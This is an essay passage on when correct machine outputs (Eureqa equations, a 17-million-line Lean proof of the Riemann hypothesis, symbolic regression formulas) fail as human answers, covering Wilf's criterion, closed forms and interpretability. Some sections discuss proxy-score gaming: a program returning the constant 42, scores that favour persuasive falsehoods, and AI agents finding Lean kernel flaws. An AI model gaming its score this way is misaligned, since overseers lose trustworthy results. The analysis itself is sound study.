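# When correct machine answers fail human standards of what counts as an answer

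## Correct outputs, answers and explanations

A computer can return a correct result that the person who asked for it will not accept as an answer. The person objects to the answer's form, which includes its length, vocabulary and structure, and the reasons given or omitted. Scientists and mathematicians have faced this problem for decades. It matters more now that AI systems settle questions people could not, because those systems learn from scores, and it is much easier to score whether a result is correct than whether anyone can understand it.

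By 2010 the biologist Gürol Süel had sent measurements from inside single bacterial cells to Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt at Cornell University, whose program Eureqa searches for equations that fit data. Süel wanted to find the main principles governing the organism. Eureqa returned two equations that matched the data and also accounted for new data. "We don't know what they mean," Lipson said in Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010). He added that the group could not publish an equation it could not explain. Scientists were still trying to work out what the equations meant when Science News' *Software Scientist* later profiled the program.

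In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code with no written explanation. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, though no one had read all of it.

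Suppose a print shop wants a rule for deciding which job to run next. A program tries millions of rules on past orders and picks one. The rule is to multiply each job's printing time by the square root of the hours left until its deadline, and run the job with the smallest product. Late deliveries fall by a fifth, but nobody in the shop can say why the rule uses a square root or what sort of week would make it fail.

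Each result can be judged on whether it is correct, whether it answers what someone asked, and whether it explains anything. The bacterial equations are correct if they agree with measurements, including measurements not used to fit them. The proof is correct if every step follows by the rules of logic. The print shop's rule is correct only in the sense that it has a good record so far. Whether a result is an answer depends on the question. Those 17 million lines completely answer "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?", and the shop knows which job to run next, but it is doubtful whether Süel, who asked for principles, got any. None of the three results explains anything. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

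People found correct answers they couldn't explain long before computers existed. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, recall that Johannes Kepler found the elliptical orbits of the planets by trial and error, using the best observations of the time. Isaac Newton later described the process that produces those ellipses. Both accounts fit the planets well, but people could also use Newton's to predict what would happen in situations where nobody had data.

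### What a proof assistant checks

A proof in a journal is an argument in ordinary language and symbols that skips whatever a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof gives every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software, as Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The software, called a proof assistant, combines a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with a program that checks them. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant mathematicians use most. Its shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Formalising proofs used to be slow human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about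 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines.

Trust in Lean depends on its kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof against the permitted rules. The much larger software around the kernel, which helps people and AI systems find and write proofs, doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains. The kernel itself could contain a mistake, and the consequences would be severe. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) points out that the right kind of flaw would allow a proof of the proposition "False", from which every other statement follows. After AI agents found weaknesses in the kernel, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced four additional checkers, so a flaw would now have to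 get past several separately written programs. One of the new checkers comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is.

No kernel checks whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Suppose someone writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and the statement is false. It still compiles, though no proof of it could. An expert can spot this mistake in seconds when the statement is two lines long. But one recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions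 beyond those in Mathlib, and somebody has to read them to check that the statement is right.

A formal proof can also be sound but prove something other than the intended theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, according to the Xena post, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have assumed that the code proved the paper's main result.

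A machine check does not assess how a proof is written. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a machine can verify a formal proof "without recourse to intelligibility". When the company Math Inc. formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, it produced about 500,000 lines. Hales reports that later pruning cut this to about 200,000. Both versions are equally acceptable to the kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs.

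### How symbolic regression finds a formula, and what a heuristic is

Ordinary regression starts from a formula of known shape, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers to fit the data. Symbolic regression looks for the shape as well. The user supplies a library of variables, constants and operations (addition, multiplication, perhaps sine or logarithm), and the program searches through formulas built from them. It stores each formula as an expression tree. In Makke and Chawla's example, x₁x₂ − 2x₃, the minus sign is at the top of the tree, and below it are two multiplications, one of x₁ and x₂ and the other of 2 and x₃. The usual measure of error is the sum over all data points of (y − f(x))², the squared gap between the measured value y and the formula's value f(x).

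The classic search method is genetic programming, which borrows from biological evolution. The program starts with a population of random trees, nearly all useless. It keeps those with smaller error, swaps branches between them, alters a few symbols, and repeats this many times. Given measurements of two electric charges, the distance r between them and the force, an ideal run would end at kq₁q₂/r², which is Coulomb's law.

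Error alone makes a poor guide, because a formula can always pass closer to the data points if it has more terms, and some of what it then fits is noise. Most programs therefore also penalise size. A simple version minimises

error(f) + λ · size(f),

where size counts the symbols in the formula and λ sets how much accuracy one symbol is worth. Say that one formula has 7 symbols and an error of 4.0, and another has 30 symbols and an error of 3.5. With λ at 0.1 the totals are 4.7 and 6.5, and the short formula wins. With λ at 0.01 they are 4.07 and 3.8, and the long one does. The data do not dictate λ. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, whose work is the subject of Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, thought that this left too much to the taste of the programmer. They ranked formulas instead by how far each one compresses the data,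 and their program still sometimes returned several equally good formulas for the same measurements. When data are noisy enough, they showed, no method can recover the equation that generated them.

Neither a formula's error nor its size measures whether it is physically meaningful. When the goal is only to minimize error, "any equation that fits the data could be found" (*Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, 2023). Size penalties have long been routine, yet Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues still list correct but physically meaningless expressions among the field's open risks in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (2025). *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) found that most researchers nevertheless equate an interpretable formula with a short one.

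A heuristic is a rule for choosing or searching that gives good results without a guarantee. The print shop's rule is one, and so is genetic programming, which breeds trees to find a good enough formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) notes that finding the best formula is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no method to do it quickly in every case. People often know roughly why their heuristics work, as a cook knows why to taste the soup before adding salt. This becomes a problem when a machine finds a rule by testing and the test results are the only evidence for it. A valid proof stays valid even if nobody understands it, but a rule that worked in the past may fail when conditions change, and it is hard to tell which changes matter without knowing why the rule worked.

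### Why the form goes wrong

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. This is difficult largely because of how these systems learn. In one common kind of training, a system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Genetic programming also favors high scores, but it selects directly among formulas.

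Suppose a proof scores 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if not. A ten-page proof with one clear idea and a ten-million-line proof with none that anyone can find both score 1. Training then favors neither, so the system produces whichever it happens to reach first. Even if all the mathematicians waiting for the result want the ten pages, their preference has no effect unless someone puts it into the score, or at least into the request. Sometimes the person in charge knowingly gives up on readability. Alpöge let the Riemann proof grow because "I can't produce anything readable anyway" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). With formulas, a score based only on error can actively favor less readable results, since it rewards every extra term that reduces the error.

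*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He worries that this includes building better AI. Explanation may lag behind, because a program can definitely test whether a proof is valid, but nobody has a comparably definite test of whether it makes sense to a number theorist. People who cannot follow a result have to rely on whatever checked it. For a formal proof, that is a reasonable bet, given several independent proof-checking kernels. No kernel exists for a business plan or a medical rule, so the person's own understanding may be the only check on everything the score left out.

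A machine that gives a correct but unreadable answer has done what it was asked, and anyone who wants a readable answer should ask for one and score for it. But readability and meaning can't be measured directly, so the designer has to score a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with what is wanted. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

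Lipson and Schmidt filmed a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, whose motion is chaotic, and wanted the program Eureqa to find what stays constant in it. They had in mind something like the conservation of energy. Lipson told Science News that in an early round the program returned 42, which does stay constant while a pendulum swings. If the score is how little an expression varies over the recording, nothing can beat a bare number. A penalty on size would have favored it further, because no formula is shorter than a single constant. Lack of variation had looked like a good test for a law of nature as long as people had only physical quantities in mind, but the search was not limited to those.

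### Three other failures

The answer 42 was true, so its failure differs from that of a plain wrong answer. By contrast, three of the OpenAI papers, none of them with Lean code, had the form mathematicians are used to but had to be retracted because a sign error made the mathematics wrong.

A persuasive wrong answer is worse, because its presentation leads people to accept it when they shouldn't. Such answers are likely where the score is people's approval, since a reader may prefer a confident, well-organised falsehood to a clumsy truth. The Riemann case is nearly the reverse, since its score measured correctness but not readability. Training on people's preferences, the most natural remedy for unreadable results, could therefore introduce new errors.

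An opaque model can still give a plain output. A neural network may pass the pixels of a photograph through millions of numerical units and output the word "dog". Hardly anyone can say how it got there, but everyone understands "dog" and can look at the photograph. Whether a model gives a plain answer can depend on the question. Makke and Chawla describe a network trained on the same charges and distances that lead to Coulomb's law. An engineer who wants the force between two particular charges gets a number, which is a plain answer. A physicist who asks how force depends on distance would have to accept the network itself, with all its layers of weights, as the answer, and would probably refuse.

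The same correct output can therefore be fine for one person and useless to another. Anyone who wants machines to give usable answers has three problems to solve. The first is whether the wanted form can be specified, since Süel could hardly have said in advance what would make an equation meaningful to him. The second is whether a system can be trained to produce that form without finding another answer that, like 42, is correct but useless. The third is whether anyone can evaluate the result, which means finding out whether people have understood an answer or only feel that they have.

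## When a true statement counts as an answer

Suppose someone asks how many prime numbers there are below a million. The reply "as many as there are primes below a million" is true but tells them nothing new. "78,498" is also true, and it answers the question. Other true replies are harder to classify. A list of every prime from 2 to 999,983 would determine the number, but the person would still have to count the entries.

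Logicians have tried to say in general which replies are answers. A common starting point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, is Charles Hamblin's idea that a question sets up a choice among its possible answers, which are propositions. Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel looked for what they called a direct answer, one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer can be false. Most theorists treat "Gerald Ford was" as a wrong answer to the question of who was President of the USA in 1978, and "Someone over three inches tall was" as no answer at all, but the philosopher David Braun counts the second reply as correct. Reciting the primes is not a direct answer in Belnap and Steel's sense, because it gives more than the number, but it is an answer in inquisitive semantics, a newer theory that counts anything that resolves the question,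 however much else it conveys.

Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, give a more exact account. They treat a question as a partition of all the ways the world might be, which means a division into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Each group corresponds to one complete answer. If only Paul and Nina might come to dinner, "Who is coming?" makes four groups: both, only Paul, only Nina, and neither. "Paul is coming" is a partial answer because it leaves two groups possible, both and only Paul.

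What the asker already knows matters too. Let J be the set of possibilities that the asker has not yet ruled out, and P the set in which the reply is true. The reply completely answers the question if every possibility in both J and P lies in the same group. If the asker knows that Paul and Nina go everywhere together, "Paul is coming" is a complete answer after all. A tautology never helps, because it rules nothing out. The description "the winner of the 1976 election" tells you who was President in 1978 if you know who won in 1976. If you don't, it still gives you something to look up, and Groenendijk and Stokhof call such a reply an indirect answer.

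The account handles mathematics poorly. On the usual view, there are 78,498 primes below a million in every possible world, so the question about primes has only one group. Groenendijk and Stokhof call a question with one possible answer tautological and say it is not a proper question. "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" would then not be a proper question either. "78,498" and the useless reply would also convey the same information, since both are true in every possible world. Groenendijk and Stokhof acknowledge that their theory inherits the shortcomings of the possible-worlds framework. To explain why people accept one reply and refuse the other, we have to look at how each presents the number.

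### Why a numeral ends the questioning

The same puzzle arises in school algebra. A student who has to solve x² − 6x + 9 = 0 rewrites it as (x − 3)(x − 3) = 0, then as x − 3 = 0, then as x = 3. All four equations are true of the same number, yet only the last is the solution. Lawrence (2021), in *Giving the Value of a Variable*, names four conditions that it meets. The x has to be the same unknown that the problem introduced. The value has to be of a permitted kind. For example, x² + 5x + 6 = 0 has the solutions −2 and −3, but it has none if x must be a natural number. The student has to give as many values as the problem asks for. Finally, the equation has to be in a canonical form, which is roughly the form in which people expect a solution.

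The standard answer to a question about a particular number is usually a numeral. Suppose you ask which number has some property, and someone tells you it is the number greater than zero that equals its own square. You can fairly reply, "Yes, but which number is that?" (the example is from Heylen's *The epistemic significance of numerals*). If the answer is "one", that question makes no sense. Saul Kripke called a term like "one" a buck-stopper. In *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers*, he held that our buck-stoppers are decimal numerals and the matching number words, and that a proper notation reveals a number's structure. The numeral 347, for instance, shows three hundreds, four tens and seven ones.

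Philosophers have disputed both parts of Kripke's view. Kim (2021), in *On the Buck-Stopping Identification of Numbers*, accepts that decimal numerals stop the buck but argues that Kripke's explanation has counterintuitive consequences. Kim's alternative depends on how we specify a number's position in the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on. Diana Ackerman also accepted binary and Roman numerals, and thought that favouring decimals could be called ethnocentric. Rudolf Carnap preferred the numerals of formal arithmetic, in which 3 is written s(s(s(0))), the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. Heylen remarks that the numeral for 92,648 in that notation is tens of pages long.

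Rankings of this kind mean little until someone says who has to read the numerals. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, point out that a row of 24 strokes leaves most people asking what number it is, while "24" does not. Decimal numerals fail in the same way when they get long enough. When computers multiply two sixty-digit primes to set up a secure connection, the product has 119 or 120 digits, all of which matter. Someone could read the whole numeral and still sensibly ask which number it is, and Shapiro and colleagues doubt that any reply would satisfy that person. The computer at the other end of the connection can still use the numeral.

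### Wilf's criterion

Mathematicians in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, often want to know how many objects of some kind there are for every size n. The answer has to be a rule rather than a single number, so they have to decide which rules to accept. Wilf's *What is an Answer?* (1982) starts from the complaint that evaluating a supposedly explicit solution can take more work than going through all the possibilities one by one.

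Wilf considered problems in which each whole number n comes with a finite set Sₙ, and someone wants f(n), the number of its members. One formula solves every such problem:

f(n) = Σ 1, summed over the members of Sₙ.

In other words, this means adding 1 for each member of the set. Wilf called this "unacceptable in polite society" because it only restates the question, like the useless reply about primes. But it provides a standard of comparison. Using it requires listing and counting every member of the set, so a formula worth having should take less work.

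Let List(n) be the work of producing every member of Sₙ by the fastest known method and counting them. Let Count(n) be the work of finding f(n) by the proposed solution, which may be a formula, a recurrence (a rule that computes each value from earlier ones) or any other algorithm. Wilf calls the solution effective if

Count(n) / List(n) → 0 as n → ∞.

Wilf adds a stricter grade for problems in which f(n) grows faster than any power of n. Such a problem is p-solved if the work, Count(n), grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Wilf thought this strict enough in practice, but computer scientists would find it lenient because they measure work against the length of the input. Since n takes only about log n digits to write, a power of n is exponential in that length.

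Take ten people who hand in their coats and get them back in random order. The coats can come back in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and we want the number in which nobody gets their own. Mathematicians call these orders derangements, or permutations without fixed points. The formula is

f(n) = n! · (1/0! − 1/1! + 1/2! − … ± 1/n!).

For n = 10, the formula for the number of derangements has eleven terms: 3,628,800 − 3,628,800 + 1,814,400 − 604,800 + 151,200 − 30,240 + 5,040 − 720 + 90 − 10 + 1. They add up to 1,334,961, which is how many derangements a full list would contain. For n = 20, the formula has 21 terms, while a computer listing a billion derangements a second would need about 28 years to finish. The work needed to evaluate the formula grows only like a power of n, so the problem is p-solved.

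Counting graphs is harder. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. In an unlabelled graph the points have no names, so two drawings show the same graph if moving the points around turns one into the other. There are four such graphs on three points, with no lines, one, two and three. George Pólya's theory of counting gives a general formula, which Klazar (2018), in *What is an answer?*, also discusses. It is a sum over the partitions of n, here meaning the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. If the number i occurs mᵢ times in a partition, that partition contributes

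2^g / (1^m₁ · m₁! · 2^m₂ · m₂! · … · n^mₙ · mₙ!),

where g is half of [the sum of gcd(i, j) · mᵢ · mⱼ over all pairs i, j, minus the number of odd parts], and gcd is the greatest common divisor. For n = 3 the partitions 1+1+1, 2+1 and 3 contribute 8/6, 4/2 and 2/3, which add up to 4, as they should.

For n = 10 there are 42 partitions, and their contributions add up to 12,005,168 graphs. Adding 42 terms is far less work than drawing every graph, and the difference grows with n. On 100 points there are more than 10^1,300 graphs but only 190,569,292 partitions, so the problem is effectively solved. But the number of partitions grows roughly like e raised to a multiple of √n, which eventually overtakes any fixed power of n, so the problem is not p-solved by this formula.

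Wilf asked whether some better formula would do it in polynomial time. The question was still open in 2018, according to Klazar. That year, in *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics*, Pak credited Wilf with the conjecture that no such formula exists, but said he did not believe it because László Babai had found a much faster method for telling whether two graphs are the same. Pak admitted the connection was indirect.

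A sum over partitions can sometimes be computed quickly, without listing the partitions. For example, the number of partitions of n, written p(n), can be computed from a recurrence in which n · p(n) is the sum of σ(k) · p(n − k) for k from 1 to n, where σ(k) is the sum of the divisors of k. For n = 4 this gives 1·3 + 3·2 + 4·1 + 7·1 = 20, so p(4) = 5. Wilf therefore hoped that the graph problem might also have a fast formula.

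### When the answer changes

A standard textbook of number theory said that there is no formula for π(n), the number of primes up to n. Taken literally this is false, since adding 1 for each prime up to n is a formula. Wilf proposed that the statement meant nobody had an effective solution. A fast version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out multiples, could list the primes up to n in about n/log log n steps, so a formula would have to be faster than that to count as an answer. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko of Bell Laboratories read a preprint of Wilf's article and found an algorithm that is, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than the square root of n. Wilf reported their result in a note added in proof.

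People who complained that the primes had no formula may have had something more like this in mind:

π(n) = the sum, for k from 2 to n, of ⌊((k−1)! + 1)/k⌋ − ⌊(k−1)!/k⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean "round down". For k = 5, 25/5 is 5 and 24/5 rounds down to 4, so the difference is 1. For k = 6, 121/6 rounds down to 20 and 120/6 is exactly 20, so the difference is 0. The difference is 1 whenever k is prime and 0 otherwise. The formula is correct, fits on one line and needs only school arithmetic. But using it to count the primes below a million would mean computing factorials more than five million digits long. Pak describes it as repeated divisibility testing in disguise. Although it looks far more like an answer than Lagarias and Odlyzko's algorithm, it is much less useful for finding π(n).

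Since List(n) refers to the fastest known method, a formula can also stop being an answer. Imagine a formula for π(n) that takes n/√(log n) steps. It would have been effective in 1982, when listing took n/log log n. If someone then listed the primes in n/log n steps, listing would be faster than the formula. Wilf anticipated this and accepted it. Klazar thinks this makes the first definition a rule of thumb and not really a mathematical definition, though he grants that Wilf intended it.

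### What ease of calculation leaves out

Wilf's criterion measures only how easily people can calculate with a formula. Wilf acknowledges that one might also want an answer in order to estimate how fast f(n) grows, to find patterns in its divisibility, or to enjoy its elegance. Pak argues that "there is no one notion of a 'good formula'", using the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 as an example. The usual definition, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, is good enough for calculating. A formula containing the golden ratio makes it obvious that each number is eventually about 1.618 times the one before. A third formula, which raises a small table of numbers to the nth power, is a fast way to calculate a distant term.

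A rule that is fast to compute can still be hard to learn from. Pak gives a recurrence for labelled graphs in which every point has exactly three lines. It finds each count from the previous four, and one of the multipliers contains 108n³ − 441n² + 501n − 104. A computer can use it to compute the counts quickly, so the problem is p-solved, but it's hard to see from the recurrence why there should be that many graphs. Wilf had complained about answers "so messy and long" that the disease seemed preferable to the cure, but messiness doesn't count against a formula under either of his definitions. An unreadable million-line program would also pass if it ran fast enough. When Pak wants to understand what is being counted, he prefers a bijection, an explicit pairing of the objects with simpler ones.

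Even as a measure of effort, the criterion has gaps, because both definitions concern what happens as n grows without limit. A formula that is slower than listing for every n up to a trillion, and faster only beyond that, could count as an effective solution even though nobody would ever use it.

Klazar found another gap in the second definition, which doesn't account for the size of the output. His example uses the Catalan numbers, which count certain trees, among other things. Let f(n) be the nth Catalan number when that number is even, and 1 when it is odd. The output is sometimes huge and sometimes a single digit, so f(n) doesn't steadily outgrow every power of n and the definition doesn't apply. Klazar proposes to call an algorithm a closed formula if its running time is at most a fixed power of the combined length of n and f(n), both written in digits. Unexpectedly short outputs are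 the awkward cases because they leave the algorithm less time. He calls this definition the "precise and definitive notion" of a closed formula. It is more precise than Wilf's, but it is also based only on running time, so Pak's objection applies to it too.

Outside combinatorics, the best-known explicit solution that no one can use is for the three-body problem, which is to work out how three bodies, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, move under one another's gravity. In the 1880s a prize competition in honour of King Oscar II of Sweden called for the positions of any number of such bodies as series that converge at all times. The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found a solution of this kind for three bodies and published it in full in 1912. It covers every case in which the system has some overall rotation, which rules out all three bodies colliding at once. An ordinary power series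 in time breaks down, partly because two of the bodies may collide. Sundman replaced time with a variable in which the motion continues smoothly through such a collision, then rescaled that variable so that the whole past and future fit between −1 and 1, where his series converges.

Sundman's series converges extraordinarily slowly. In 1930 D. Beloriszky estimated that the accuracy astronomers need would take at least 10^8,000,000 terms. Astronomers instead work out the forces on the bodies, move each body a little way, and repeat. Wilf wrote about counting, but his comparison applies here too, because the series takes more work than the step-by-step method, just as a bad formula takes more work than listing. For three bodies, the series is still very nearly what the competition required, and it established that a convergent series exists, but it is no use for predicting where the Moon will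 be next March.

### Closed forms

Mathematicians also judge an answer by the operations used to write it. They ask for a closed form, an expression built from a limited set of familiar operations, but they disagree about which operations to allow. In *What is a closed-form number?*, Chow proposed a definition that *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026) restates. Under this definition, the closed-form numbers are the smallest collection of complex numbers in which you can always add, subtract, multiply, divide (except by zero), and take exponentials and logarithms. The collection contains e, √2, which is exp(½ log 2), and π, because log(−1) is π times the square root of −1.

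The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has one real solution, about 1.1673. If Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials is true, that number isn't in Chow's collection of closed-form numbers. *Can the quadratrix truly square the circle?* (2024) defines a collection that includes the solutions of every polynomial equation whose coefficients belong to it, so 1.1673… has a closed form under that definition. Jonathan Borwein and Richard Crandall observed in *Closed Forms: What They Are and Why We Care* (2013) that almost everyone accepts π + log 2 as a closed form, but some people balk at Euler's constant, 0.5772…. Their definition includes a large family of infinite series.

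For sequences, the definition can conflict directly with Wilf's. *How to do Monthly problems with your computer*, by Nemes, Petkovšek and colleagues, calls a formula closed if it combines a fixed number of hypergeometric terms. A term is hypergeometric if the ratio of each value to the one before is one polynomial in n divided by another, as it is for 2ⁿ and n!. By this definition the derangement numbers have no closed form. Their formula has 11 terms for the ten coats and 21 for twenty, so the number of terms isn't fixed. Wilf co-wrote the paper, and had earlier used derangements as his "clearcut" example of a problem with an answer.

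A closed form can also be unreadable. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* shows that a single operation, E(x, y) = exp(x) − log(y), together with the number 1, produces every number in Chow's collection. The exponential of x is E(x, 1), the logarithm is E(1, E(E(1, x), 1)), and writing x + y takes nine nested uses of E.

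## Formulas that fit the data but cannot be interpreted

A formula can be correct, quick to evaluate and in closed form, and a scientist may still be unable to interpret it. People use "interpretable" for at least four properties, and the usual formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, T = 2π√(L/g), has all four. It is sparse, meaning it has few terms or symbols. It is simulatable, meaning a person can work out the output by hand. For example, a pendulum 1 metre long, with g at 9.8 metres per second squared, takes about 2 seconds. It is decomposable, meaning a person can say what each part represents, with L the pendulum's length and g the strength of gravity. Physicists also know the mechanism behind it and can derive the formula from Newton's laws for small swings.

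A formula often has some of these properties but not others. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Conor Rowan and Alireza Doostan, engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder, argue that researchers commonly make the mistake of equating interpretable formulas with short ones, when interpretability ought to involve a mechanism. They sorted sixteen earlier works by what each seemed to mean by "interpretability". All sixteen used sparsity as a criterion, eight also included how easily a reader can see the formula's behavior over a wide range of inputs, and only two included a physical mechanism.

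Few of the sixteen papers defined "interpretable", so Rowan and Doostan mostly had to infer its meaning from context. Sometimes the confusion is explicit, as when one team describes its models as "sparse and hence interpretable". Lipson and Schmidt made the weaker claim that their concise expressions were "amenable to human interpretation", which is compatible with thinking that somebody still has to interpret them. The survey is good evidence that researchers use the word loosely, but weaker evidence that they all think a short formula needs no interpretation.

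### Short formulas without a mechanism

One of Rowan and Doostan's thought experiments concerns a beam fixed at one end, with a force F pushing on the other. A program fits the displacement u of the free end as

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. An engineer will recognise the first term as the beam acting like a spring, and the second as the beam getting stiffer as it bends further. The engineer can also see where the formula must fail. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, pushing harder than 10 bends the beam less, and a push of 20 doesn't bend it at all.

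Now let F be the hours a student spends studying for a test, and u the student's score relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer clear what the two terms stand for, or whether the decline after ten hours is an error or an effect of exhaustion. The engineer could interpret the beam formula only because of what engineers already know about beams, and so had little to learn from it.

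In another example, a program finds an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid. Three of its terms are familiar: they describe the fluid carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The fourth, λ₄|∂c/∂x|c, is the concentration multiplied by how steeply it changes from place to place. It is short, but nobody recognises it. Rowan and Doostan respond to the objection that the term is unfamiliar because it isn't physical. They argue that scientists could never discover anything if they could interpret an equation only by knowing beforehand which terms are meaningful.

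Kepler's short laws of planetary motion had no known mechanism for about 70 years, until Newton derived them. Scientists also knew the simple ideal gas laws for decades before anyone could explain them by the motion of molecules.

Rowan and Doostan also argue that a formula can be interpretable without being short. Their example is a formula for the energy stored in a deformed rubber-like material. It has eleven fitted constants, and most of it is inside one logarithm, with exponentials raised to fractional powers. Hardly anyone could tell by looking at it how the material behaves, but Rowan and Doostan count it as interpretable because engineers know what stored energy is and how it fits into the theory of solids.

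Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable if it can be derived from basic physical principles, or if it is an empirical component of a model derived from them. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer can treat classical thermodynamics as basic, while a statistical physicist derives it from something deeper. The basic principles themselves are not interpretable, since there is nothing further to derive them from, so a program that discovered a new one would not have found anything interpretable. More generally, Rowan and Doostan doubt that a discovery can be both novel and interpretable when prior knowledge is lacking.

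Kepler's laws show that a short formula may lack a known mechanism. The claim that a long one can be interpretable is less convincing. In the rubber formula, the engineer understands only the quantity on the left of the equals sign, and understood it before anyone fitted the formula. Rowan and Doostan accept that their verdict would be the same if a large neural network replaced the formula. But then their definition gives no reason to prefer a ten-symbol formula for stored energy to a network with a million weights, and most engineers would want such a reason.

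Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, avoid this problem by separating interpretability from explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's form, and they compare it to the length of the model's shortest description. Explainability concerns whether people can connect the model to what their science already knows. They hold that a model must be at least partly interpretable to be explainable, and that a genuine discovery needs a high degree of both. In these terms, Kepler's laws were interpretable from the start and became explainable with Newton. This seems clearer than saying that nobody could interpret the laws before Newton.

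The doubt about novelty depends on what "can be derived" means. Kepler's laws followed from Newton's all along, but nobody in Kepler's lifetime could have shown it. If the test is what people can derive today, a law like Kepler's starts out uninterpretable and may become interpretable later, as Rowan and Doostan accept. Basic principles conflict with interpretability by definition. But much of what scientists call discovery is neither a law like Kepler's nor a basic principle. A researcher may find diffusion, a familiar mechanism, where nobody expected it, and that result is both new and easy to interpret. Rowan and Doostan count this as "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework. Their doubt therefore applies to fewer discoveries than it first appears to, but it does apply to Süel, who wanted a program to supply principles that biologists didn't have.

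Defenders of short formulas reply that people can use them before knowing why they are true. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* points out that physicists can use a mathematical law to reason about problems far beyond its original scope, as they did with Newton's law of gravity. It grants that symbolic regression's value over other kinds of machine learning remains unproven in healthcare. *Explainable AI* (2026) recommends giving up some accuracy for models that expose general mechanisms.

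Perhaps the best defence comes from Rowan and Doostan themselves, who write that sparsity "leaves the door open for future interpretation". Someone might one day derive a three-term equation from physical principles, but it is hard to imagine deriving the nested functions of a neural network that way. Kepler's laws were simple enough for Newton to derive, and doing so helped to confirm his theory.

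In a later paper, *From inverse problems to neural operators*, Rowan (2026) makes a stronger claim for simplicity, taking it as an empirical fact that the true equations governing physical systems have few terms and a simple form, without nested functions. If so, a short formula that fits the data is more likely to be the true one. Rowan cautions that scientists may have favoured simple equations partly because they are easier to work with. The earlier paper also mentions that some complex systems have never been reduced to a few principles, despite attempts.

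### A score learned from readers

Experts in the relevant science have to judge whether a formula has a mechanism, but researchers can test simulatability and decomposability on anyone who can read a formula. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed both notions for machine learning models in general. In 2020, people who wanted a program to find interpretable formulas usually just had it minimise the formulas' size. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to find out from readers what makes a formula hard to interpret.

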